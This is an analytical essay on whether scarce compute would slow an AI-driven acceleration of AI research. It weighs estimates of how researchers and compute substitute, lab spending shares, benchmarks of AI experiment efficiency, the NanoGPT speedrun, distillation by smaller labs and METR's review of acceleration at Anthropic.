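Researchers also have to wait for one another. Redwood Research thinks a company would gain much less from having four times as many equally good staff than from having staff who work four times as fast. Standard models judge whether an explosion is possible from how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress feeds back into research. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI adds a separate limit on how far researchers can divide a project, coordinate the pieces and put them back together. Millions of AI researchers could hit that limit even with plenty of chips. AI workers have some advantage because they can be faster as well as more numerous, but speed does not help while they wait for a training run.

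The longest waits are for final training runs, which can take three months or more. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes months to train, progress cannot become very fast. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much this would matter. Labs could improve an existing model through repeated post-training instead of starting again, but it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

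Forethought argues that long training runs would delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because labs can use better algorithms to shorten them. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a lab could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times the effective compute. If each later run were also a third as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take three months in total. But the lab would need another thirtyfold gain in efficiency before each run. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, one such gain takes about 18 months, so AI researchers would have to find the later ones in weeks and then days, using experiments that also take time to run.

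## Do researchers and compute substitute for each other in the data?

Whether a fixed supply of compute caps what extra research labour can achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ from what AI labs buy. One version of their model gives 2.58, which implies that labour and compute substitute easily for each other. The other gives −0.10, effectively zero, which implies that extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more compute for experiments.

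### What four labs bought as prices changed

Changing prices make the estimate possible. Suppose the price of compute halves while pay stays the same. If σ is 1, a cost-minimising lab buys twice as much compute per employee, and the split of its budget does not change. If σ is 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per employee, so its compute spending per employee triples. If σ is 0, it buys the same amount of compute per employee, so that spending halves.

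Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is a lab's experiment compute, $H$ its headcount, $w$ its average pay and $r$ the price of compute. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations is one firm in one year. Every firm has its own constant, so lasting differences between the firms do not affect the estimate.

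Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the labs bought so much more of it per employee that staff's share of total spending fell. Buyers behave this way when one input can easily replace another. The resulting estimate of the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A second calculation, which allows for errors in the data, roughly doubles the standard error to 0.66 but still leaves the estimate well above 1.

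### Why the two versions disagree

The other version of the model assumes that labs need near-frontier experiments, which cost more as final training runs grow. If the price of compute halves while final runs become ten times as large, an experiment at a fixed fraction of their size costs five times as much. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to staff between 2014 and 2024, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. The labs still spent a growing share of their money on experiments. If they could easily have replaced experiments with staff, that share would have fallen, so in this version the same spending looks like evidence that researchers and compute are strong complements.

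In the equation, the change adds one term for final-run compute:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{training}} + \text{constant}$$

This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even with the larger standard error, the top of the 95% confidence interval is only about 0.7, close to the figure for American manufacturing that sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have cited.

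Whitfill and Wu leaned towards the near-frontier version in an earlier draft, though the paper takes no side. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding final-run compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ. This test is weak with these data, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experiment compute and set it at one third of final-run compute. The added variable is therefore three times the numerator on the left-hand side, and it would probably have absorbed much of the effect of prices whichever version was true.

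### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods. The table shows standard errors in brackets. Except in the last row, these allow for errors in the data.

| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
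| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Only the near-frontier column shows qualitatively similar results in every case, although Whitfill and Wu describe all the results that way. In the other column, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements, although the difference from 1 is within the margin of error. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 0.89 would cap the gain from unlimited labour at about 300-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude 1. The evidence for easy substitution is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

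The last row corrects for a different problem. If researchers became more productive for some other reason, labs might have paid them more and also given them more chips, which would look like a response to prices. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price ratio that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers, which should affect what a lab pays but not how its research works. The results barely changed, but in the near-frontier version local wages predict the price ratio only weakly, so the correction is less reliable there.

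The pay figures are partly guesses. Company accounts cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, which makes 13 observations at most. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu relied on job advertisements, news reports and websites such as Glassdoor, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. The headcounts include sales and office staff as well as researchers. Four firms are too few for the standard errors to be reliable. Compute per employee and relative pay both rose through most of the period, so anything else that grew steadily over the same decade could explain the pattern equally well.

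The assumption that experiments use a third as much compute as final runs comes from press reports of OpenAI's spending in 2024. If final runs took about a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI later estimated, other research used nine times as much as final runs, or 27 times the assumed ratio. Denain and Wu's figures imply that other research used about seven times as much compute as final runs at Z.ai and three and a half times as much at MiniMax.

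The results could be wrong if the ratio changed over time, as it did at the Allen Institute for AI between two generations of models. An error of the same size in every year would not affect them, because each firm's constant would account for it.

Such a change affects the near-frontier estimate much more. The number of near-frontier experiments depends on this ratio, so fixing the ratio at one third makes the number the same for every firm and year. The equation then contains no information about how labs substituted between experiments and staff. It measures whether labs with final runs of a given size employed more or fewer people as relative prices changed. Their staffing hardly changed, which is weak evidence that researchers and compute are strong complements.

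The raw-compute estimate of σ can stay above 1 despite a large error of this kind. If pay rose tenfold relative to compute prices and the ratio of experiments to final runs rose steadily by a factor of 27, the estimate would increase to about 4. If the ratio fell by a factor of 27 instead, the estimate would be about 1.15.

But that version ignores improvements in algorithms. If more efficient algorithms made every experiment cheaper, the price of experiments fell faster than the price of chips, and labs responded less strongly to that fall than the estimate implies. If algorithmic efficiency grew three times as fast as the ratio of pay to chip prices, the corrected σ would be about 1.4. This correction moves the estimate towards 1 but cannot take it below 1.

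Both versions also treat all staff as interchangeable. Like the manufacturing estimates Davidson criticised, they may therefore not apply to AI systems that are faster or more skilled than human researchers.

### What spending shares imply

A second method needs only one year of accounts. Suppose a lab spends $7 billion on compute and $3 billion on research staff. Increasing compute by 1% would cost $70 million, and increasing staff by 1% would cost $30 million. If the lab has divided its money well, the last dollar buys as much progress in either place, so the extra compute must achieve 7/3 as much as the extra staff. If doubling both inputs also doubles research effort, the two elasticities add up to 1, and they must be 0.7 and 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues prove the general rule:

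$$\text{elasticity of research effort for an input} = \frac{\text{spending on that input}}{\text{total research spending}}$$

At all three companies for which Epoch AI has collected figures, compute costs more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined, according to its *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. The compute figures include the cost of serving customers, which the table leaves out.

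| Company | Period | Research compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | Up to $2.9 billion | At least 59% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |

Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so $2.9 billion is an upper limit on staff costs. The Chinese companies' figures cover all staff, including those who do no research, which makes compute's share look too low. But research compute includes final runs, which are not used to find better methods. If we remove them using Denain and Wu's estimates, compute's share falls to about 70% at both Chinese companies.

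Anthropic's more recent accounts are less informative about research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure made up 53% of those costs. Sacra's figures put the share at about 55% for the first nine months. An outside estimate suggests that at least two thirds of the first-half compute spending went to research. Two thirds would be about $6 billion, compared with $8 billion for everything other than compute. Compute would then make up 43% of research spending if all of that $8 billion paid for research staff, and 60% if half of it did.

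For OpenAI, the staff share of combined spending on staff and research compute depends heavily on what is counted. The company reportedly paid $700 million in salaries in 2024. That is 41% of the total if compute spending was the $1 billion that press reports labelled research compute, but only 13% if it was $4.5 billion, Epoch AI's estimate for all research compute except final training runs. Salaries also leave out stock, which makes up much of the pay at AI labs. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, the staff share under Epoch AI's estimate rises from 13% to 28%.

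Most of these figures imply that labour's elasticity is roughly 0.3, below the 0.55 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers. At 0.3, staff who worked four times as fast would improve algorithms 1.5 times as fast, compared with 2.15 times at 0.55. If σ is 1, an elasticity of 0.3 also lowers the returns to research, corrected for fixed compute, to about 0.4 to 0.6, short of the 1 needed for acceleration.

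### When the spending rule fails

An economist cannot infer σ from spending shares alone, because a lab that spends 70% of its budget on compute might be able to replace compute with labour easily or not at all. The economist also has to see how the share changes when prices change, as in the regression.

The rule also assumes that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. If chips are scarce, as Anthropic's expensive short-term deals in 2026 suggest, compute's share of spending understates its importance. Hiring is also limited, because new staff need training and managers can absorb only so many at once. When these limits keep a lab from hiring as many people as it wants, labour's share understates its importance instead.

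Labs also make many of these decisions years in advance. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, some lasting until 2045. Its compute bill each year therefore reflects what it expected when it signed the contracts. Compute spending is also rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A company changing that fast is unlikely to have its inputs in perfect balance.

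A lab may also be wrong about what works. Cunningham and colleagues point out that its spending shares would then still show how valuable the company believes each input is. One commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by 50%, while doubling its GPUs would raise it by only 18%. If so, Anthropic should have been spending more than twice as much on researchers as on chips, but it spent more on chips. Either the guess is far off or something prevents the company from hiring more researchers. The guess is more likely to be wrong, since Anthropic has a strong incentive to notice such a large mistake in its spending.

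### How close is AI progress to feeding itself?

The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which includes Whitfill and Wu among its authors, uses the spending rule for another purpose. It asks whether better AI now speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. The condition has three parts:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. Under the spending rule, $g_R$ is the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. In the calibration, efficiency and effort both grow about threefold a year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. The parameter $\varepsilon$ is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of points a model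 gains when its training compute, or its algorithmic efficiency, rises about 2.7-fold.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that threshold, a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15%. This eventually raises efficiency by about 15%, just enough to add another point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

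The actual gain appears to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point.

That figure is probably too high as an average. The fourfold gain is the staff's estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider exaggerated, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only people's work, not the whole of research. If labour's elasticity is between 0.3 and 0.55, quadrupling labour would raise research productivity by only about 3% to 5% a point.

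But the latest gain could be well above the average over 16 points. If AI had added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight, the recent gain would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The true path was surely less extreme, but the gain per point seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

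The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold growth in efficiency is a 2024 estimate that covers only pre-training. Epoch AI's later best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise it again. If effort now grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, the threshold is about 9%, the same as the rough estimate. So the calibration does not rule out that acceleration has already begun, although correcting for labour's limited share of research makes it unlikely on these numbers.

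The spending rule gives another estimate of $\varepsilon$. Older studies of AI models imply that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more agents. The rule multiplies that percentage by the agents' share of research spending to get the increase in research effort. If agents take a tenth of the budget, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. For an increase of 15%, agents would have to take at least half of the budget. No lab has published the real share. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in six months suggests that labs are still discovering how useful agents are, so the current share may be much lower than their value warrants.

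### Measurements that would settle it

The most direct test would be for a lab to divide comparable teams at random into four groups. One would keep its usual resources, one would get twice the staff, one twice the experiment compute, and one twice both. Random assignment would remove the main flaw in the historical data, where pay, chips and headcount moved together. Whitfill and Wu plan similar randomised trials. Cunningham and colleagues also recommend them but warn that they would be expensive.

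Even a well-run trial would produce noisy results. A few ideas produce much of the progress in AI, so one team's lucky discovery could outweigh the effect of its budget. Teams would also share discoveries, which would make the differences between the groups look smaller than they are.

Doubling the staff is also too small a change to distinguish between the competing values of σ. The table shows how much research output would grow if compute stayed fixed and the two inputs had equal weights.

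| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

A trial that doubled the staff might detect an extremely low σ, but it could hardly distinguish a σ of 1 from one of 2.58. With a hundred times the labour, the difference would be obvious. Since no lab can add that many people to a team, the extra labour would have to come from AI agents, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest using because they are cheaper. The lab would have to pay for the agents' chips separately, so that the agents did not use up the teams' experiment compute. The result would also depend on how good the agents were, since a hundred poor researchers may add little however much compute they have.

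A survey of research managers would cost far less. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The answers would give a useful estimate of the weights on labour and compute, but not of σ, because managers can't distinguish a 41% gain from a 47% gain by guesswork. Asking about tenfold changes as well would be better, although few managers have experienced changes that large.

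None of this would show whether the need for experiments grows with the size of the final model, which is where the two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model differ. To test this, a lab could repeat the trial with teams working on models of different sizes. If a fixed amount of compute held back the teams with larger models much more, that would support the near-frontier version.

Labs could measure the effect of better AI on research by giving similar researchers different generations of the same model. If the models were one point apart, noise would hide the difference between a 9% and a 15% gain in research productivity. Over eight points, gains of 9% per point would compound to double productivity, while gains of 15% would triple it.

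Changes in the price of compute can provide evidence without an experiment. Compute mostly became cheaper between 2014 and 2024, but the yearly rental price of an H100 rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If labs can replace compute with staff, they should have responded by shifting some of their spending towards staff. Economists could check this using quarterly figures for spending on research pay, experiments and agents, if they could separate the effect of higher chip prices from that of rising pay.

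## Can better experiments make up for scarce compute?

A lab that cannot get more chips can try to learn more from the ones it has. If its researchers could reach each conclusion with half the computing power, the lab would gain about as much as it would from doubling its chips.

### Ways to learn more from each chip

Researchers who can reliably predict a result can skip the experiment and use the chips for questions where they are unsure. They also need to know how much scores vary by chance. If identical runs differ by 1%, a single run that scores 0.5% better is hardly evidence of an improvement, and a lab that builds on it may waste many later runs.

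Labs can also stop bad runs early. Suppose a lab has 16 ideas, and a full test of each occupies one chip for 16 days. Testing them all takes 256 chip-days. If the lab runs all 16 for two days and then continues only the best four, it needs 88. This saves about two thirds of the compute, but it works only if the best ideas are already ahead after two days.

Faster code gets more useful operations out of the same chip, but no program can exceed the chip's peak speed. If training runs achieve 15% to 35% of that peak, as Denain and Wu assumed, perfect code would make them about three to seven times as fast. Less precise arithmetic can raise the peak somewhat.

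The biggest savings come from predicting large runs from small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average error in predicting text (its loss) and $C$ is training compute. The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. For the LSTM, $A$ is 39.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.067. For a Transformer with components typical of 2017, $A$ is 74.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.089. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer.

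| Transformer's training compute (FLOP) | Extra compute an LSTM needs |
|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | 6 times |
| $10^{16}$ | 14 times |
| $10^{17}$ | 29 times |
| $10^{22}$ | 1,300 times |

The Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The largest LSTM runs used about $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the last row is an extrapolation to 100,000 times as much training compute.

Small runs were enough to show that the Transformer would win, but the prediction of how much it would win by has a wide margin of error. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller, their estimate of the total efficiency gain from all the methods they studied, 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023 models, ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold.

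A well-known prediction from small runs turned out to be wrong. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan concluded that labs should use most of their extra compute to make models bigger rather than to train them on more text. For a run of $10^{22}$ FLOP, their rule implies a model with about 41 billion weights trained on 40 billion tokens, while DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study implies about 5 billion weights and 320 billion tokens. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of OpenAI's models and to how OpenAI had counted weights and started its training runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who followed the older rule at the scale of 2023 models would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, though it is unclear how many developers followed it.

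### Testing AI models against experts

AI may already be better than human experts at getting results from limited compute, at least on small problems. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. They keep the tasks secret but published a similar one that they did not use. In it, a researcher must select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion in messy web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts clean text as well as possible.

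The AI model being tested describes each experiment in words and interprets the results, while a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes all the code and runs every experiment on a single H100, so differences in coding skill should not affect the scores. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or five days, whichever comes first. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

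The main measure is how much compute a model and an expert each need to reach the same score. If an expert's final result took 40 hours of compute and a model matched it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, most of which was pay. The comparison was fairly strict on the model, since it compared the model's average over six attempts with the best human attempt. However, the experts could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments, which many researchers at the labs now do.

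The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no clear acceleration. The two rates can differ this much because progress on a task usually slows as an attempt goes on. For example, if scores rise with the fourth root of compute, a model that stays 20% ahead of an expert will reach the expert's final score in about half the time. So the three-month figure is relevant to how much compute a lab could save, not to how fast the best result from a fixed budget is improving.

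The models still have obvious weaknesses. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through.

More thinking seems to help AI agents use experiment compute more efficiently. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it wrote down predictions and set conditions for stopping runs. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiment compute, while the total cost of an attempt rose by 53%. The margin of error for the efficiency gain includes no improvement, so this is only weak evidence that labs can replace experiments with agent compute.

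### What eight small tasks leave out

TasteVal's tasks do not test whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one, because researchers get their final score at the same scale as their experiments. Frontier labs often run larger trials to answer that question. The efficiency figure also applies to experiments run one after another, so a researcher who is twice as efficient needs half the time on one chip, but not necessarily half as many chips.

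Every task also has a quick and reliable score, while researchers at labs often have to invent their own measures of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. However, the experts had not worked under the same restriction, and four tasks are too few for a firm estimate.

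The test gives researchers a problem, so it doesn't measure whether they can judge which problems are worth solving. Models seem weaker at that kind of judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

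None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined existing methods. But the human experts invented nothing either, so the short time limit may be partly responsible.

Jaffe and Sherburn also combined their trend with the test for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now comes with about 16% more efficient use of experiment compute. In a fully automated lab, that would be enough for acceleration if a point were also worth at least 21% more agents. Existing estimates of that second figure run from 15% to 30%. If human researchers still took a third of the budget, the condition would fail whenever experiments took more than about 30% of it. Experiments probably take more than that at most labs today. The calculation assumes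 that skill on one chip grows at the same rate as skill at frontier research.

### Methods that gain most at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they studied, measured in logarithms, to two changes that help more at larger scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the switch from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's. The other methods together improved efficiency by a factor of 2.6.

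The measured speed of algorithmic progress therefore depends on model size. The table shows the estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 at different amounts of training compute.

| Training compute | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | About 20 times | 1.3 times |
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 155 times | 1.6 times |
| Typical of notable models in 2023 | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |

The middle row comes from an earlier version of the paper, which put the frontier gain at 21,400-fold by 2025, or about 2.2 times a year by Epoch AI's calculation. The pattern may be stronger than the paper suggests, because Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20-fold at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain grew with scale.

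Such methods are hard to discover with small runs because the new idea has to beat a baseline that researchers have tuned for years. At small scale, its advantage may be smaller than the effect of a badly chosen setting, or it may even look worse. For example, a hypothetical design might improve relative to today's models as quickly with compute as the Transformer did relative to the LSTM, but not match them until $10^{22}$ FLOP. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, it would be about 4.5 times as efficient as today's models. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would need 20 times as much compute for the same result, and most researchers would drop it.

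A careful researcher could still notice that the gap narrowed as the models grew. That would require good runs at several sizes, each tuned separately, for an idea that loses every comparison. A lab could do this for a few favourite ideas, but not for hundreds. Small tests can also favour ideas that fail at larger scale. Forethought describes a study that found that filtering training data helps at low compute but can become harmful when compute is high enough. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

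Epoch AI infers that labs would struggle to improve algorithms very quickly without also increasing training compute. Researchers need large runs to discover which methods scale, and large final runs to benefit from those methods. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no further gain until the lab has enough training compute to use them.

Epoch AI treats this dependence on training compute as a reason to doubt a software intelligence explosion, but still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. AI researchers might find methods that help a great deal at the current scale, or they might improve the training data. In the year before Epoch AI's essay, capabilities rose without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought adds that the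 dependence on compute could also favor an explosion, because each increase in scale may make previously useless methods work. An explosion that began with much larger clusters than today's might then have more to discover, even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

### A contest with trials that cost less than a dollar

The NanoGPT speedrun is a useful test of what people can discover with very small experiments. Entrants in this public contest try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, entrants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. At $2 per GPU-hour, one run at the latest record's speed costs about 40 cents, although entrants have to repeat their runs many times to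 tell real gains from noise.

The contest produced at least one discovery that larger labs use. The entry that set its third record introduced Muon, a new algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai later used it to train much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Later entrants invented a new form of attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates words to one another.

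However, most of the speed-up came from elsewhere. Techniques that entrants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adapted ideas multiplied the speed by a further 3, and ideas that originated in the contest by 1.6. Some of the borrowed ideas came from companies with far more compute. For example, one entrant gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released software tool. The contest therefore shows that trials that use little compute are good for combining and tuning known methods, and occasionally lead to an important new one.

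The 31-fold gain in under two years also exaggerates the pace of discovery, because the starting recipe was close to the one OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019. Spread over seven years, the gain is about 1.6-fold a year, according to *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a later post by Gundlach. The 700-fold fall in GPT-2's training time over the same period also counts better use of the hardware. The yearly figure matches the earlier paper's rate for models of $10^{18}$ FLOP, but this is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the paper's experiments imply a 2.9-fold gain and the contest a 6.8-fold gain.

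None of the contest's methods clearly works better at larger scale. When entrants applied them to a model 12 times as big, the gains were similar or slightly smaller. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to scale.

For human entrants, labour is the main cost. In July, METR (2026) estimated from interviews that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400. METR then had AI agents work on the March 2026 record, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR says this was partly because its set-up gave the agents constant access to four machines full of H100s. But the result also illustrates how compute can become the main expense once labour is cheap, even when a single trial costs less than a dollar.

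The agents achieved little for the money. Apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but after no more than about $3,000, the money would have been better spent on human labour. These results are already dated, since METR did not test the stronger models released that summer.

### Labs with a tenth of the compute

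Chinese companies and developers of open models offer a larger test, because many of them compete with labs that have ten times their compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways such companies can keep up: inventing better methods, copying richer labs' methods and training on the output of their models.

Labs with less compute do invent things. DeepSeek developed a form of attention that needs less memory (MLA) and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute (GRPO). A shortage of chips may encourage such work, since a lab with smaller training runs loses less when a risky design fails. But OpenAI and Google, which have far more compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. One would expect this if compute helps researchers make discoveries,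 though richer labs can also pay for the best staff, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Copying saves compute because the follower already knows that an idea works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for o1. OpenAI had already run the experiments that showed the approach was worth pursuing. Followers still have to work out the details themselves, as the heavy spending on experiments at MiniMax and Z.ai suggests. Richer labs can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models.

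The third method, usually called distillation, probably helps poorer labs the most. A company collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar ones. About 4 billion tokens were enough to give smaller models much of R1's reasoning ability. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 72%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

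Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but that all three methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It admits that the evidence is thin. Chinese and open models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the leading models, which suggests that efficient research and copying can keep a lab with less compute from falling further behind but don't let it catch up.

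The success of these companies is therefore weak evidence that a leading lab could manage with far fewer chips. They save much of their compute by relying on experiments and models that richer labs have paid for. A leading lab has no stronger model to distil and fewer proven ideas to copy, so most of its savings would have to come from its own discoveries.

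## How much has AI assistance sped up the labs, and how much did compute contribute?

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and AI assistance probably accounts for most of the speedup. It is less clear how much the speedup depended on extra compute for experiments.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the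 analysis.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a previous estimate was about 1.7. The new estimate includes unreleased models, and he notes that someone who looked only at public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared.

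The estimate is sensitive to METR's choices. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later acceleration, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

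The index also covers mainly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are approaching the top scores on many of its tests. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on several measures at about the time labs began training reasoning models. It found none on a benchmark that allows models only five attempts to produce working code and no outside tools, possibly because labs had not trained their models for those conditions. Scores can therefore rise faster partly because labs train for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

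Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to judge the role of compute. METR itself found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

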